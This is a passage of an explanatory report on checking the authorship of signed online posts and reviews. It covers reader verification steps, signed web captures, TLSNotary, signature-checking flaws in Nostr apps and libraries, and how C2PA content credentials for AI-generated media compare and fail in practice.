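If every account required a $50 phone, taking over the system in the first row would cost about $12 million, compared with about $2,000 without random selection. But the calculation assumes that every honest user who is selected writes a review. Few people would write 38 reviews a month, let alone 128, and the protection weakens when selected users don't write them.

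The team tested the prototype on 2,200 virtual machines, simulating a million users. With 100 reviewers per item and every machine following the protocol, it handled 53 reviews a second, or about 4.5 million a day. This fell to 11 a second when 25% of the phones and 80% of the servers broke the protocol. Anonymity slowed the system considerably, since it could process 263 reviews a second with ordinary signatures. A typical phone would use about 70 megabytes of data a day to help run the blockchain, and sending a review would take less than a second.

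This design suits news articles and staff surveys, where anyone selected can read the item and answer. It's less suitable for kettles, because few of 100 random users will own the right one. The system can limit the selection to people who follow a topic, but an attacker needs only a certain share of the eligible accounts, so a smaller pool takes fewer accounts to attack. If 500 people had registered as owners of Ana's kettle and the share from the first row still applied, about 120 accounts would be enough.

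## Checking a post as a reader, and how checks go wrong

Suppose Ben is shopping for a kettle in late November and finds Ana's review on the shop's site. It has one star and the text "Boils slowly. Our café has two." Ana's signed record has four stars and the text "Boils fast." Ben has never heard of Ana, but he wants to know whether she wrote this review.

1. **Find the outside copy.** Ben first saves the shop's page with its address and the time, because the shop may correct the page once someone complains. He then looks for Ana's record through her profile, a search engine or her own domain.
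2. **Get the key from a source the shop doesn't control.** He takes Ana's public key from her website, compares its fingerprint with one from a second source, and looks for a revocation.
3. **Rebuild the canonical form.** If he has the exact file that Ana signed, he leaves it alone. Otherwise, he runs the record through an RFC 8785 program.
4. **Check the signature.** His software uses the key from step 2 and ignores any key that came with the record.
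5. **Check the date.** He verifies the timestamp and asks other hosts, or a public log, whether Ana has signed a later version.
6. **Compare the record with the shop's page.** He compares the name, product, rating and text, ignoring harmless differences such as curly quotation marks. He then looks at the page again while logged out, in case the shop shows different readers different versions.

If Ben compared the two texts before checking the signature, he would learn that they differ but not which is genuine, since the outside copy could be forged.

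| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid and the text matches | The shop is showing Ben what Ana's key signed | Whether the review is true, whether a newer version exists, and what other readers see |
| The signature is valid but the text differs | The shop's page doesn't show the version that Ana's key signed | Who made the change |
| The signature is invalid | This copy of the record is not what Ana's key signed | Whether someone tampered with it or a program changed a line break. It is no evidence against the shop |
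| The key has changed | At least one source of the key is out of date or false | Whether Ana replaced her key or an impostor did |
| There is no outside copy | Almost nothing | Whether Ana ever signed the review, and whether a host lost or removed her copy |

A timestamp check can also fail for innocent reasons. *ArchivioMD* lists a damaged file and a misconfigured certificate among the possible causes, but describes repeated failures across several authorities as extraordinary. If an article's signature fails, the note recommends looking in the log for a later entry, which may record an ordinary correction.

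Few readers will do all this by hand, since the note's instructions use Python, OpenSSL, Git and two more specialised programs. The last step reads the article's text from a file, and if the reader takes that file from the site's export, the signature check passes even if the page shows different text.

### Who changed the text?

Ben finds a valid signature but a different text. The shop may have rewritten the review, but Ana may also have edited it and forgotten to sign the new version, or she may be trying to frame the shop. Someone else may have stolen her password and edited the review.

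A timestamp from before the review went up doesn't rule out a false accusation planned in advance, because Ana could timestamp the four-star version in the morning and post the one-star version in the afternoon.

When Ana submitted her review, the shop would sign a receipt containing the record's hash, the review's address and the time, which would show what she sent. She could still edit the review a week later, get a second receipt, and show people only the first. The shop can protect itself by accepting only edits that Ana has signed. If it then displays one star, it should be able to produce her signature on a one-star version. If it can't, it either changed the review or accepted an edit it had promised to refuse, so it is responsible either way. A thief with her password but not her private key couldn't edit the review.

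WebProof, proposed in an individual draft on the IETF's site, comes fairly close to such a receipt. A website would publish a proof of a page's content, authorship and time at a standard address and anchor the proof in a blockchain, which would make later changes to the page detectable. But the shop could alter Ana's review first and then publish a proof of the altered version.

### Signed captures

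Someone other than the shop can also record what its page showed. WACZ, a file format for saved web pages, lets the person or organisation that made a capture sign it. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, describe how to check one:

1. The reader's software hashes the saved files and compares the results with a list inside the capture.
2. It hashes the list and checks the signature on that hash.
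3. In the stronger of two variants, it checks that the signing key belongs to a named web domain, and that a timestamp authority dated the signature within 10 minutes of the stated capture time.

In the weaker variant, the capture contains only a public key, and the reader has to find out whose it is. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an Associated Press article that embedded a tweet Starling Lab had captured and signed. Readers can still see the captured version if the author or the platform changes or removes the tweet.

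If a library's capture of the shop's page from 3 November shows four stars, Ana probably didn't submit one star originally. Weekly captures would also narrow down when the rating changed, but they wouldn't show whether Ana or the shop changed it.

The signature identifies who made the capture but doesn't prove what the server sent. Ana could edit the page in her own browser, capture the result and sign it, so Ben needs a capture from someone he trusts. Kreymer and colleagues mention a proposal called signed exchanges, in which the web server signs what it sends, but the shop would have to support it.

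### Proofs of what a server sent

A saved web session can't prove to Ben what the shop sent Ana, even though browsers use TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, to detect tampering. At the start of a session, Ana's browser checks the shop's certificate and agrees on secret keys with the shop. Every later message carries a code computed with a key that both sides have. Ana's browser can use the code to confirm that the message came from the shop, because nobody else has the key. Ben can't rely on the code, because Ana has the key too and could have written the message herself.

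TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, adds a witness, called the notary, to the session. The notary and Ana's software each hold part of the key, so Ana can't compute a valid code alone. The notary then signs a statement that a real session took place and commits to the data that passed through it. Ana can reveal her review and hide her password, and the notary never sees either. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) stresses that nobody can add a notary afterwards, so the protocol doesn't help an author who discovers a change and has only an old browser session.

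Ben has to trust the notary, because it could have helped Ana invent the whole session. He can require statements from several independent notaries and accept the result only if enough of them agree. With a threshold of three, Ana would need to corrupt that many notaries to deceive him.

The statement covers data in both directions, so Ana could notarise the session in which she submits her review. This would give her much of what a receipt offers, without the shop's help. It wouldn't cover an edit she made later in an ordinary session.

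The witness makes the session use much more data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* projected an upload of about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte reply would need 25 + 10 + 4 = 39 megabytes. In a lighter mode, the witness relays the encrypted traffic instead. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker who can redirect the witness's connection to a fake server could deceive the witness. The software works only with TLS 1.2, an older version that some sites may refuse. PSE, the group behind TLSNotary, has paused its work on TLS 1.3.

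For a public review page, a signed capture by a trusted library takes less work than TLSNotary and requires about the same trust. TLSNotary is more useful for pages that only Ana can open, such as the form where she submits the review.

Even without any of this evidence, a large number of mismatches can suggest that the platform changed the posts. Suppose 20 authors who don't know each other all find that the shop shows a higher rating than they signed. If authors' forgotten edits were equally likely to raise or lower a rating, the chance that all 20 raised it would be about one in a million. An organised group could still fake such a pattern.

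### Nostr apps that accepted forged posts

On Nostr, where authors sign every post, the reader's app is supposed to check the signature. Kimura, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Not in The Prophecies*, found that several popular apps didn't do this properly. They studied all 56 Nostr specifications and found seven flaws, which they combined into eight working attacks. Their conference slides, *Not Sealed* (2025), give the number of implementations as nine, while the University of Osaka's *The world's first comprehensive security evaluation of Nostr* refers to tests of five major clients.

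According to the slides, the apps Plebstr and FreeFrom never called the signature-checking function when a profile arrived. An attacker could copy Alice's signed profile, replace her Bitcoin address with his own, and send the result to a relay. Bob's app would display it as Alice's, and Bob's next tip to her would go to the attacker. The same omission let attackers forge posts.

Damus, a popular iPhone app, did check signatures, but it remembered the results in a cache to save work:

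1. Damus received Alice's real profile, checked the signature, and noted that the event with this identifier was valid.
2. The attacker put the same identifier on a forged profile.
3. Damus found the identifier in its cache and accepted the forgery without checking the signature.

A Nostr event's identifier is the hash of its contents, so the Damus app could have caught the forgery by recalculating the hash. Instead, it accepted the identifier that the relay supplied.

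Kimura and colleagues also found that Nostr had no way to confirm who owned a public key, which left its apps open to key substitution even if they checked every signature correctly. They recommend comparing keys through another channel or using a public key directory that outsiders can audit.

The study's website, *Not in The Prophecies*, lists the repairs. The team first reported problems to Damus in the summer of 2023, and version 1.6 removed the vulnerable cache code in November. In December, the team found vulnerabilities in that version and in Plebstr, FreeFrom and the iPhone version of Iris. Iris switched to different code that month, for unrelated reasons, and FreeFrom released a patch in February 2024. By July, Plebstr had become Openvibe and dropped its vulnerable private messages. The site now describes only past versions of the four apps as affected.

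Relays can be dishonest, and the specification doesn't guarantee that every relay checks signatures, so a phone client can't safely skip the check to save battery on the assumption that relays have done it. Two other clients, Amethyst and Iris's web version, verified everything with negligible delay. Kimura and colleagues point out that a missing check is also more dangerous on Nostr, which has no login behind the signature, than on an ordinary social network, where an attacker would still have to log in as Alice.

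### The 2026 advisories

A similar mistake turned up again this year in nostr-relay-pool, a Rust library that programs use to connect to relays. RustSec's *Verification cache poisoning allows forged Nostr events to bypass signature validation* (2026) reports that the library added each event to its cache of checked events before checking the signature, and left it there if the check failed. When the same event arrived again, the library found the entry and skipped the check, so an attacker only had to send a forged post twice. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0224* (2026) gives the advisory's publication date as 1 August. Version 0.44.2 adds an entry only after a successful check.

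That version still had other problems. RustSec's *Processing of unverified relay events* (2026) explains that the library looked up an event's claimed identifier in its database before verifying the event, and a match could make it skip verification. The cache also recorded successful checks under a 64-bit hash instead of the full 256-bit identifier. An attacker who can predict this hash could use an ordinary computer to prepare 2^32 harmless events of his own and 2^32 forgeries. These make 2^64 pairs, so he could expect about one pair to share a hash. He would get the harmless event accepted first and then send the forgery with the same hash.

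Version 0.44.3 fixed both problems. The library's developers have since moved its functions into a larger package and stopped maintaining it separately, according to OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0243* (2026), so programs that still depend on it need to switch.

OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0226* (2026) describes a different mistake, in software for Nostr wallets. The software took the sender's key from the incoming message and never compared it with the key of the wallet the user had set up, so an attacker could sign a message with his own key and the software would treat it as the wallet's. Ben would make the same mistake if he skipped step 2 and checked the review with whatever key came with it.

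### A valid result for the wrong text

Programs that check signatures have failed outside Nostr too. OpenPGP.js, a widely used library for PGP signatures, could report a valid signature while returning text the author never signed. According to Codean Labs' *CVE-2025-47934*, an attacker needed only one genuine signature by an author to make any message look like that author's. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47934* (2025) adds that the flaw did not affect detached signatures, which are kept separate from the message, as Ana's is. The developers fixed the flaw in versions 5.11.3 and 6.1.1.

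Programs can also differ in what they check. Mladenov, Mainka and their co-authors (2019) tried forged PDF files on eight online signature checkers and fooled six. They suspected the forgeries worked because PDF had no standard checking procedure, so every program had its own.

Published test vectors wouldn't have caught the flaw in Plebstr or FreeFrom, because an app with no signature check accepts every genuine example. Developers also have to test that their software rejects a record with one changed word, a record signed with a stranger's key, an old identifier on new text, and the same forgery sent twice.

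### Why a "verified" badge is weak evidence

A platform can display a checkmark beside any text, including text it has altered. The checkmark also may not confirm who owns the account. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly over a blue checkmark that users could buy. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a Polish regulator's summary, reports that the Commission found the checkmark did not confirm the account holder's identity. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the checkmark exposed users to impersonation fraud.

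A site can go further and send each visitor's browser a program that checks the signature, as the WordPress plugin *Signed Posts* does. But the site supplies that program, and *Trust on Reload* (2026) warns that a web server can send altered code at any time without leaving traces. The server can also send the altered code to only a few people, as Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* notes, so an expert who inspects the page may get the unaltered version.

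Browser makers and other companies are working on a remedy called WAICT. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains the design:

1. A website lists the hashes of its code files in a manifest and puts the manifest's hash in a public log.
2. Independent witnesses confirm that the log has only grown.
3. The visitor's browser checks the witnesses' signatures and blocks any script that the manifest doesn't cover.
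4. The browser comes with a list of participating sites, so an attacker who takes over a site can't quietly switch the protection off.

Firefox's experimental Nightly edition contains an early prototype. A related browser extension, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, had 32 users in mid-2026. Even a finished version would protect only the site's code, not the reviews. The shop could log a script that puts a tick on every review, and the browser would run it, so someone would have to read the code to notice.

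### Extensions, independent apps and monitors

Ben is better off with a checker that the shop doesn't supply.

| Checker | What it does | How the platform can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Compares signed records with the page on the reader's screen | It can redesign the page so that the extension no longer finds the reviews |
| Independent app | Downloads signed records, checks them and displays them itself | It can withhold records if the app depends on it for them |
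| Monitoring service | Regularly compares many signed records with the platform's pages | It can recognise the service and send it the original versions |

Only the extension reads the exact page Ben sees, so it is the best defence against a split view. But it warns only the people who install it, and they have to trust whoever publishes its updates. An independent app makes the comparison unnecessary, which suits Nostr and Bluesky, but it doesn't help kettle buyers, who go to the shop's own site. A monitoring service needs no effort from readers and can cover reviews that hardly anyone opens. It should fetch some pages through volunteers' browsers, so that the shop can't tell it apart from a customer.

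### Do readers check?

Many people who want help judging what they read often ask the platform for it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 queries in which users of X asked its AI assistant, Grok, to verify a post. That number doesn't show how many readers never asked, but it suggests that if Ben wanted to check a review, he might well start with the shop's own chatbot, which could be repeating the altered text.

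Time is one obstacle to checking. The 30 adults interviewed for *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025) rarely used systematic tools, and more often asked relatives, elders or religious leaders. One estimated that checking a story properly across several news channels took 15 to 20 minutes. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives increased both checking and accuracy. In one version of the experiment, participants earned a profile badge each time they used reverse image search on a news post, a reward that people checking product reviews don't get.

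People also misread marks that are accurate. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) showed 10 people an icon meaning that parts of a program had passed a mathematical proof. Five mentioned formal verification, and the other five took the icon as a general sign of security. Three thought it applied to the whole program. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but readers could easily make a similar mistake and think a valid signature means the review is true.

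None of these studies tested signed posts, but Ben's six steps are harder than an image search, so it would be unrealistic to rely on ordinary readers to do them.

### How far a few checkers can protect everyone

If the shop alters a review, it takes only one reader to detect the change. Suppose one reader in 1,000 uses an extension that checks signatures. If 5,000 people open the altered review, the chance that at least one of them gets a warning is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. If only 200 people open it, the chance is 18%. Extensions therefore protect widely read posts much better than obscure reviews. A monitor can check the obscure ones too without generating much traffic, since checking 10,000 signed reviews once a day means loading a page about every nine seconds.

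But public evidence helps only if someone looks at it. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys, record certificates in public logs so that owners can spot any they didn't request. Between February 2024 and August 2025, one authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company learned of them only when outsiders contacted it, around the start of September 2025.

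Cloudflare runs such logs itself and offers its customers alerts based on them. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company as admitting, "We failed three times." Its system didn't send alerts for this kind of certificate, its filters were poor, and it had left some domains unwatched because there were so many routine alerts. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a later version that leaves out alerts about certificates the company manages itself.

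A monitor for reviews would have the same trouble with false alarms. Suppose the shop has 10,000 signed reviews and has altered four of them, while 100 authors have edited theirs on the site and forgotten to sign the changes. The monitor finds 104 mismatches, but the shop caused fewer than 4% of them. If the monitor published them all as tampering, people would soon stop paying attention.

The monitor should instead write to each author first. Ana knows whether she lowered her rating, but Ben can't tell from the signature. Authors who had edited their reviews could sign the new versions, and the monitor could then publish the mismatches that authors deny causing, along with any receipts or captures. The monitor would still miss changes to reviews whose authors had died or stopped reading their email, and to the far larger number of reviews that nobody had signed.

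## How content credentials for AI-generated media compare

Ana's signature shows that someone with her key signed certain words, but not how they were written. Suppose the kettle's maker generates a realistic picture of the kettle on a windowsill with AI, and the shop shows it above the reviews. Buyers might take it for a photograph. Content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, give buyers a way to check how it was made.

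The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the standard as a way to help people understand where a file came from, including whether a person or an AI system made it. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) covers pictures, video, sound and documents, and extends the standard to live video and plain text. Version 2.4 added more methods for text.

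### From the image generator to the reader's screen

The signed data structure in the file is called a manifest. The image generator's software builds one as it saves the maker's picture:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One records that the generator created the picture and labels the source "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the term that C2PA uses for the output of a trained AI model.
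2. It hashes the picture and puts the digest in another assertion, called the hard binding.
3. It writes a claim, which names the software and lists every assertion with its hash.
4. It signs the claim and attaches a certificate for its public key. If it can, it also gets a timestamp for the signature.
5. It embeds the manifest in the picture file.

Suppose a rival later edits the picture to add a crack to the kettle's lid. The picture's hash no longer matches the hard binding, and he can't repair the mismatch without the generator's private key. He can still delete the manifest, which leaves a picture without credentials.

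A manifest inside the file can't be part of the hash it contains, so the software skips the manifest's bytes when it computes the hash (4,213 bytes in an example from the specification). The software doesn't know how long the manifest will be until it has signed it, so it first reserves space, including about 25 kilobytes for the signature, and fills in the real values afterwards. Because the hash doesn't protect the skipped bytes, C2PA requires the signing software to make sure that nothing an attacker puts there could change how the picture looks. ArchivioMD, the WordPress plugin that drops HTML tags before signing, doesn't take this precaution.

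A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires. Version 2.3 allows only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so the cryptographic warnings of December 2026 apply to content credentials as well as Ana's reviews.

A designer then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program copies the generator's manifest into the new file and adds a second manifest, which points to the first by its hash. The second manifest also records the crop, contains a hash of the cropped picture, and has the editing program's signature. Each later edit adds another manifest. A program may remove some earlier assertions, such as a photograph's location, but it has to record the removal, and it may not remove the list of edits or the hard binding.

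When Ben opens the picture, his software can check the signatures on both manifests, but it can compare only the newest hard binding with the file, because the older one describes pixels that the designer cut away. Unless someone kept the original, Ben has to trust the editing program's record of its changes.

Software that checks content credentials can report three levels of success. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if its signature is also correct and the certificate was in force at the time. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an organisation on a list the software accepts. None of these levels means that the picture is accurate, and C2PA (2025) warns in a white paper that the recorded history may be incomplete.

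### Who decides which signers count

Anyone can write and sign a manifest, so it matters whose signatures readers' software treats as trusted. C2PA publishes a list of trusted certificate authorities, which issue certificates to the makers of cameras, editing programs and AI generators. A separate list covers timestamp authorities.

To get a certificate under this system, a company submits its product to C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Reviewers check the product against technical and security requirements, and C2PA adds it to a public register if it passes. The certificates also carry security levels. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that checking tools can use these levels to separate well-protected signers from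 weaker ones. The report considers an ordinary offline camera too easy to tamper with for high-confidence results, unless it keeps its key in a secure part of the hardware.

An earlier, interim list closed to new signers on 1 January 2026. Quinn (2025) of the news-standards body IPTC explains that the list's existing certificates remain valid for older products. Readers may therefore see credentials from both systems for years.

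World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted, even though C2PA doesn't aim to judge content. Platforms also have a say in the rules, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. A reader who relies on C2PA's trust list accepts decisions made by companies that also host and edit people's posts, though committee membership doesn't let TikTok forge another company's signature.

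Ana's key isn't on the list, but her own scheme doesn't need it to be, because Ben checks the key outside the platform. The specification similarly lets software offer an "address book" in which users save the certificates of signers they have decided to trust. The software's maker is not allowed to fill it in advance. If Ana had a suitable certificate, Ben could check it with her and add it, and his software would then treat her manifests as trusted.

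### Finding a manifest after the file loses it

Websites often remove embedded information when they compress a picture. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the manifest in an online repository and using the picture itself to find it. This link, called a soft binding in the specification, can take two forms.

A watermark is a pattern that software adds to a picture's pixels, too faint for people to notice, and it can contain an identifier for the manifest. A fingerprint is a value that software calculates from the picture's visible features, without changing the picture. Near-duplicates have similar fingerprints, so software can search a database for the closest match.

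Suppose the generator watermarked the kettle picture before signing it, and the shop's website then removed the manifest:

1. Ben's software reads the identifier from the watermark.
2. It asks a repository for the matching manifest. C2PA standardised this request in version 2.2, as *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026* describes.
3. It checks the signature on the manifest it receives.
4. It shows Ben what the generator recorded, along with a thumbnail if the manifest contains one.

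The hash in the recovered manifest won't match the shop's compressed copy, so Ben learns that the picture came from an AI generator but not whether someone later retouched a detail. C2PA forbids substituting a soft binding for a hard one. Young and colleagues consider a watermark that leads to a securely signed manifest reliable enough to show the public. They consider fingerprints not reliable enough for that and expensive to run at scale, but useful to investigators who examine matches by hand.

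Recovery also depends on the repository. Its operator can lose the manifest or stop answering requests, just as one of Ana's hosts can lose her signed record.

### What the standard offers for plain text

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a free software library, describes three methods in version 2.4:

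| Method | Where the manifest goes | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters at the end of the text | Plain text that people copy and paste |
| Structured text | In a comment or a header block, which contains the manifest or its address | Source code, Markdown and similar files |
| Web page | In the page's code, or in a separate file that the page links to | Articles on the author's own site |

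Only the unstructured method could work in an ordinary review. It uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which of two forms the preceding character takes, such as a colour or black-and-white emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so software can write a manifest as a string of invisible characters.

The string would be much longer than Ana's review, "Boils fast. Our café has two.", which has 29 characters. A manifest of 4,213 bytes, the size in the specification's example, would add more than 4,200 invisible characters and take up about 17 kilobytes in UTF-8. A manifest for text could be smaller, since it needs no thumbnail, but it must still contain the signer's certificate and usually those of one or more intermediate authorities. Ana's signed record, including the signature, takes up 256 bytes.

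A review form with a length limit might reject the text, and a site that filters out unusual characters would delete the manifest. If the shop changed a straight apostrophe to a curly one, the hash would no longer match. Encypher's library also reports an error if it finds two manifests in one text, as it would if Ben pasted two signed reviews into a message.

The Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) also object to the method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, they write that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They note that Unicode has abandoned several earlier schemes for hiding information in text, but accept that this one is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of letters.

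Watermarks can't replace signatures here. Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text, and that detection gets worse on short passages. Ana's text has only 29 characters, which leaves almost no room for a hidden pattern.

The web-page method works better for an article on the author's own site, especially with the manifest in a separate file. It works poorly for the shop's page, because a page can have only one manifest but may contain reviews by 100 people, so the shop would have to sign the page. For a short post or review on someone else's platform, a small signed record on an outside host is therefore more practical than any of the three methods. C2PA also recommends external repositories for file types that can't hold a manifest, which is close to what Ana already does.

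### Point by point

| | Content credential | Author's signed post |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How did this file come about, and was AI involved? | Who published these exact words? |
| Usual signer | A camera, an editing program or an AI generator | The author |
| Who decides which signers count | C2PA, through its list and conformance programme, and whoever adds other lists to the reader's software | The reader, after checking the author's key outside the platform |
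| Where the proof is | Normally inside the file, sometimes in a repository too | On hosts that the author chooses |
| After a legitimate edit | The editing program signs a new manifest and keeps the old one as history | The author signs a new version that contains the hash of the old one |
| If the proof is missing | A watermark or fingerprint may lead to a stored manifest | The reader has to find the outside copy through a link or a search |

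The biggest difference is who may sign the next version. Only Ana's key can produce version 2 of her reviews, so an edit by the shop fails the check. Content credentials let anyone with accepted software extend the history, because a picture may pass through a photographer, an agency and a newspaper before publication. A platform can therefore alter a picture and attach a new credential that readers' software reports as trusted. The credential is useful because the platform has to sign the change in its own name and, if it is honest, describe it, but the credential doesn't show that the photographer agreed.

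A generator attaches content credentials automatically, so its users don't have to remember to sign. But readers can infer more from a missing signature on a review than from missing credentials on an image. A reviewer can publicly promise to sign every review, which makes an unsigned one suspicious, but nobody can make that promise for every camera and image generator.

### Signing as a named person or publisher

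Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the signer of a C2PA claim has been a product, not a person. If a designer types "Photo: Ana Ruiz" into an editing program, the program records the credit as a "gathered" assertion, and its signature doesn't certify that such assertions are accurate. Earlier versions had an authorship field, but Trust Over IP's *C2PA and identity overview* (2024) explains that C2PA dropped it because it didn't securely tie the name to the content.

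For names, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers people to a separate specification by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). CAWG's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation document their role in making a file, independently of the software that signs the claim. The finished manifest contains two signatures:

1. The editing program creates the hard binding for the picture.
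2. The photographer, or a service acting for her, signs a statement that gives her role and contains the hash of that binding. The statement therefore can't be moved to another picture.
3. The program adds the statement to the manifest and signs the claim.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* describes separate ways for organisations and individuals to identify themselves. A newspaper can sign with a certificate in its own name. A freelance photographer can use an aggregator, a company that verifies evidence of identity, such as accounts at other sites, and signs a summary of it.

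The reader still has to decide whether to believe the company that confirmed the name. Anyone can create a key and sign as an aggregator. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the Initiative's software therefore treats an aggregator as untrusted until someone adds it to an approved list. For news organisations, IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* collects the certificates of publishers such as Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

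An identity assertion makes a content credential much more like Ana's signature, because it names a person and ties the name to exact content. But it covers only one version. If a platform retouches the picture and adds a manifest, the photographer's statement stays with the earlier manifest and doesn't show that the photographer approved the new version.

### A retouched video

Suppose the musician Rhett Shull had uploaded a video with a content credential and his own identity assertion before YouTube smoothed his face. What viewers could learn would depend on how YouTube treated the manifest:

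| What YouTube does | What a viewer could learn from the file |
|---|---|
| Leaves the old manifest in the changed video | The bytes have changed, which ordinary compression would also cause |
| Adds a manifest that records the filter | YouTube retouched the video, and Shull's version came first |
| Adds a manifest that records only compression | Nothing about the filter |
| Removes the manifest | Nothing, unless a watermark survives and leads to Shull's manifest |

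The specification recommends that software state whether its list of edits is complete. If YouTube declared the list complete but left out the filter, it would have signed a false statement, and anyone who saved the file would have evidence of it. An unsigned label on YouTube's page would be easier to withdraw or deny.

Even an honest edit history would inform only viewers who could download the file with its manifest, or whose app displayed the history. In October 2024, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for videos with an unbroken record. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reports that creators had to use compatible tools at every stage and avoid edits that broke the record. YouTube supplies the label, so viewers who see only the label have to trust the company that might have changed the video.

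If Shull had instead signed the hash of his original and kept the file on his own site, viewers could have compared it by eye with YouTube's version. This would have worked without YouTube's cooperation, but only for viewers who found the original and looked closely.

### A rewritten review

If the shop changes Ana's review from "Boils fast" to "Boils slowly", her signed record reveals the mismatch without the shop's help, but doesn't show who caused it.

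If Ana's text carried a C2PA manifest in invisible characters, the changed word would break the manifest's hard binding. But the shop could also delete those characters, so the manifest would help only if Ana had stored a copy elsewhere. That copy would serve the same purpose as her signed record but take up more bytes.

C2PA could still be useful if the shop signed its own pages. Ben could save the page showing "Boils slowly", and the shop's signature would prove that the shop had published it, which an ordinary saved page can't prove. He would still need a receipt or a signed edit to find out who made the change.

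If the shop used a language model to shorten reviews and recorded this in the signed page's manifest, readers would know that AI had rewritten the sentence. Ana's record would show only that the wording wasn't hers.

### Keeping the credentialed original

A publisher can combine the schemes. Suppose a newspaper runs an article about cracked kettle lids with a photograph by one of its staff:

1. Its software adds a watermark to the photograph. It does this first, because the watermark changes the pixels.
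2. It signs a manifest that includes the newspaper's identity assertion, and stores a copy in a repository.
3. It keeps the finished photograph on the newspaper's own site and hashes the whole file, including the manifest.
4. It puts that hash in a signed record with the article's text, gets a timestamp, and copies the record to other hosts.
5. It sends the article to social networks, with a link to the original where they allow one.

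If a network later shows a retouched photograph without credentials, a reader can use the watermark to find the manifest, see the newspaper's name, and compare the picture with the original on its site. If the network rewrites the article, the reader can compare the text with the signed record. The record also ties the photograph to this article, whereas a content credential alone wouldn't stop someone from placing the same genuine photograph beside a story about a different kettle.

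C2PA lets software add an "update manifest" to a file later, for example to include a timestamp that it couldn't get at first. The pixels stay the same and the credential stays valid, but the file's bytes change, so its hash no longer matches the one in the article's record. The newspaper should finish such updates before it signs the record, or keep the earlier file as well.

Ana's signed review contains the hash of her photograph of the cracked lid. If her phone attached a content credential to that file, readers would also have the phone's signature as evidence that a camera took the picture, though the picture could still show somebody else's kettle. Removing the location data with an ordinary tool may break the credential. She should instead use a program that supports C2PA, which can record the removal and sign the new file.

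## Where content credentials fail in practice

Ben can use a content credential to learn about the kettle maker's picture only if the credential is still intact when he opens the file and his software displays it. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this is still uncommon. An intact credential can also mislead him. In 2025, for example, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture.

### Credentials on news sites

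Every month, the news-standards body IPTC downloads pictures from a curated list of news sites and checks what information they still contain. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), its program takes the lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site. It skips smaller pictures, and publishers have more reason to remove data from those, so the sample probably overstates how much information the sites preserve.

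For July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports C2PA manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and the other 11 are 0.16% of the sample. OpenAI signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or news agency signed any of them, so hardly any of these credentials could have authenticated a press photograph straight from the camera.

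Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when a website recompresses a signed file, and another had an expired certificate.

By 1 November, the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). That is about 40 images, so one or two publishers could change the figure noticeably. Some sites also send crawlers different files from those they send readers.

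### What five platforms did with AI-generated posts

People on social networks rarely see a manifest. The platform's software reads it and determines whether the post gets a label. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested this labeling in March 2026. Its reporter made more than 200 pictures and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

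The three companies mark their output in different ways. Google and OpenAI state in a C2PA manifest that AI made the file. Meta AI uses the same vocabulary but writes it in ordinary photo metadata, which has no signature. IPTC (2026) compared the results with these methods to work out which signals each platform was ignoring:

| Platform | AI-generated posts it labelled | What it recognised or missed |
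|---|---|---|
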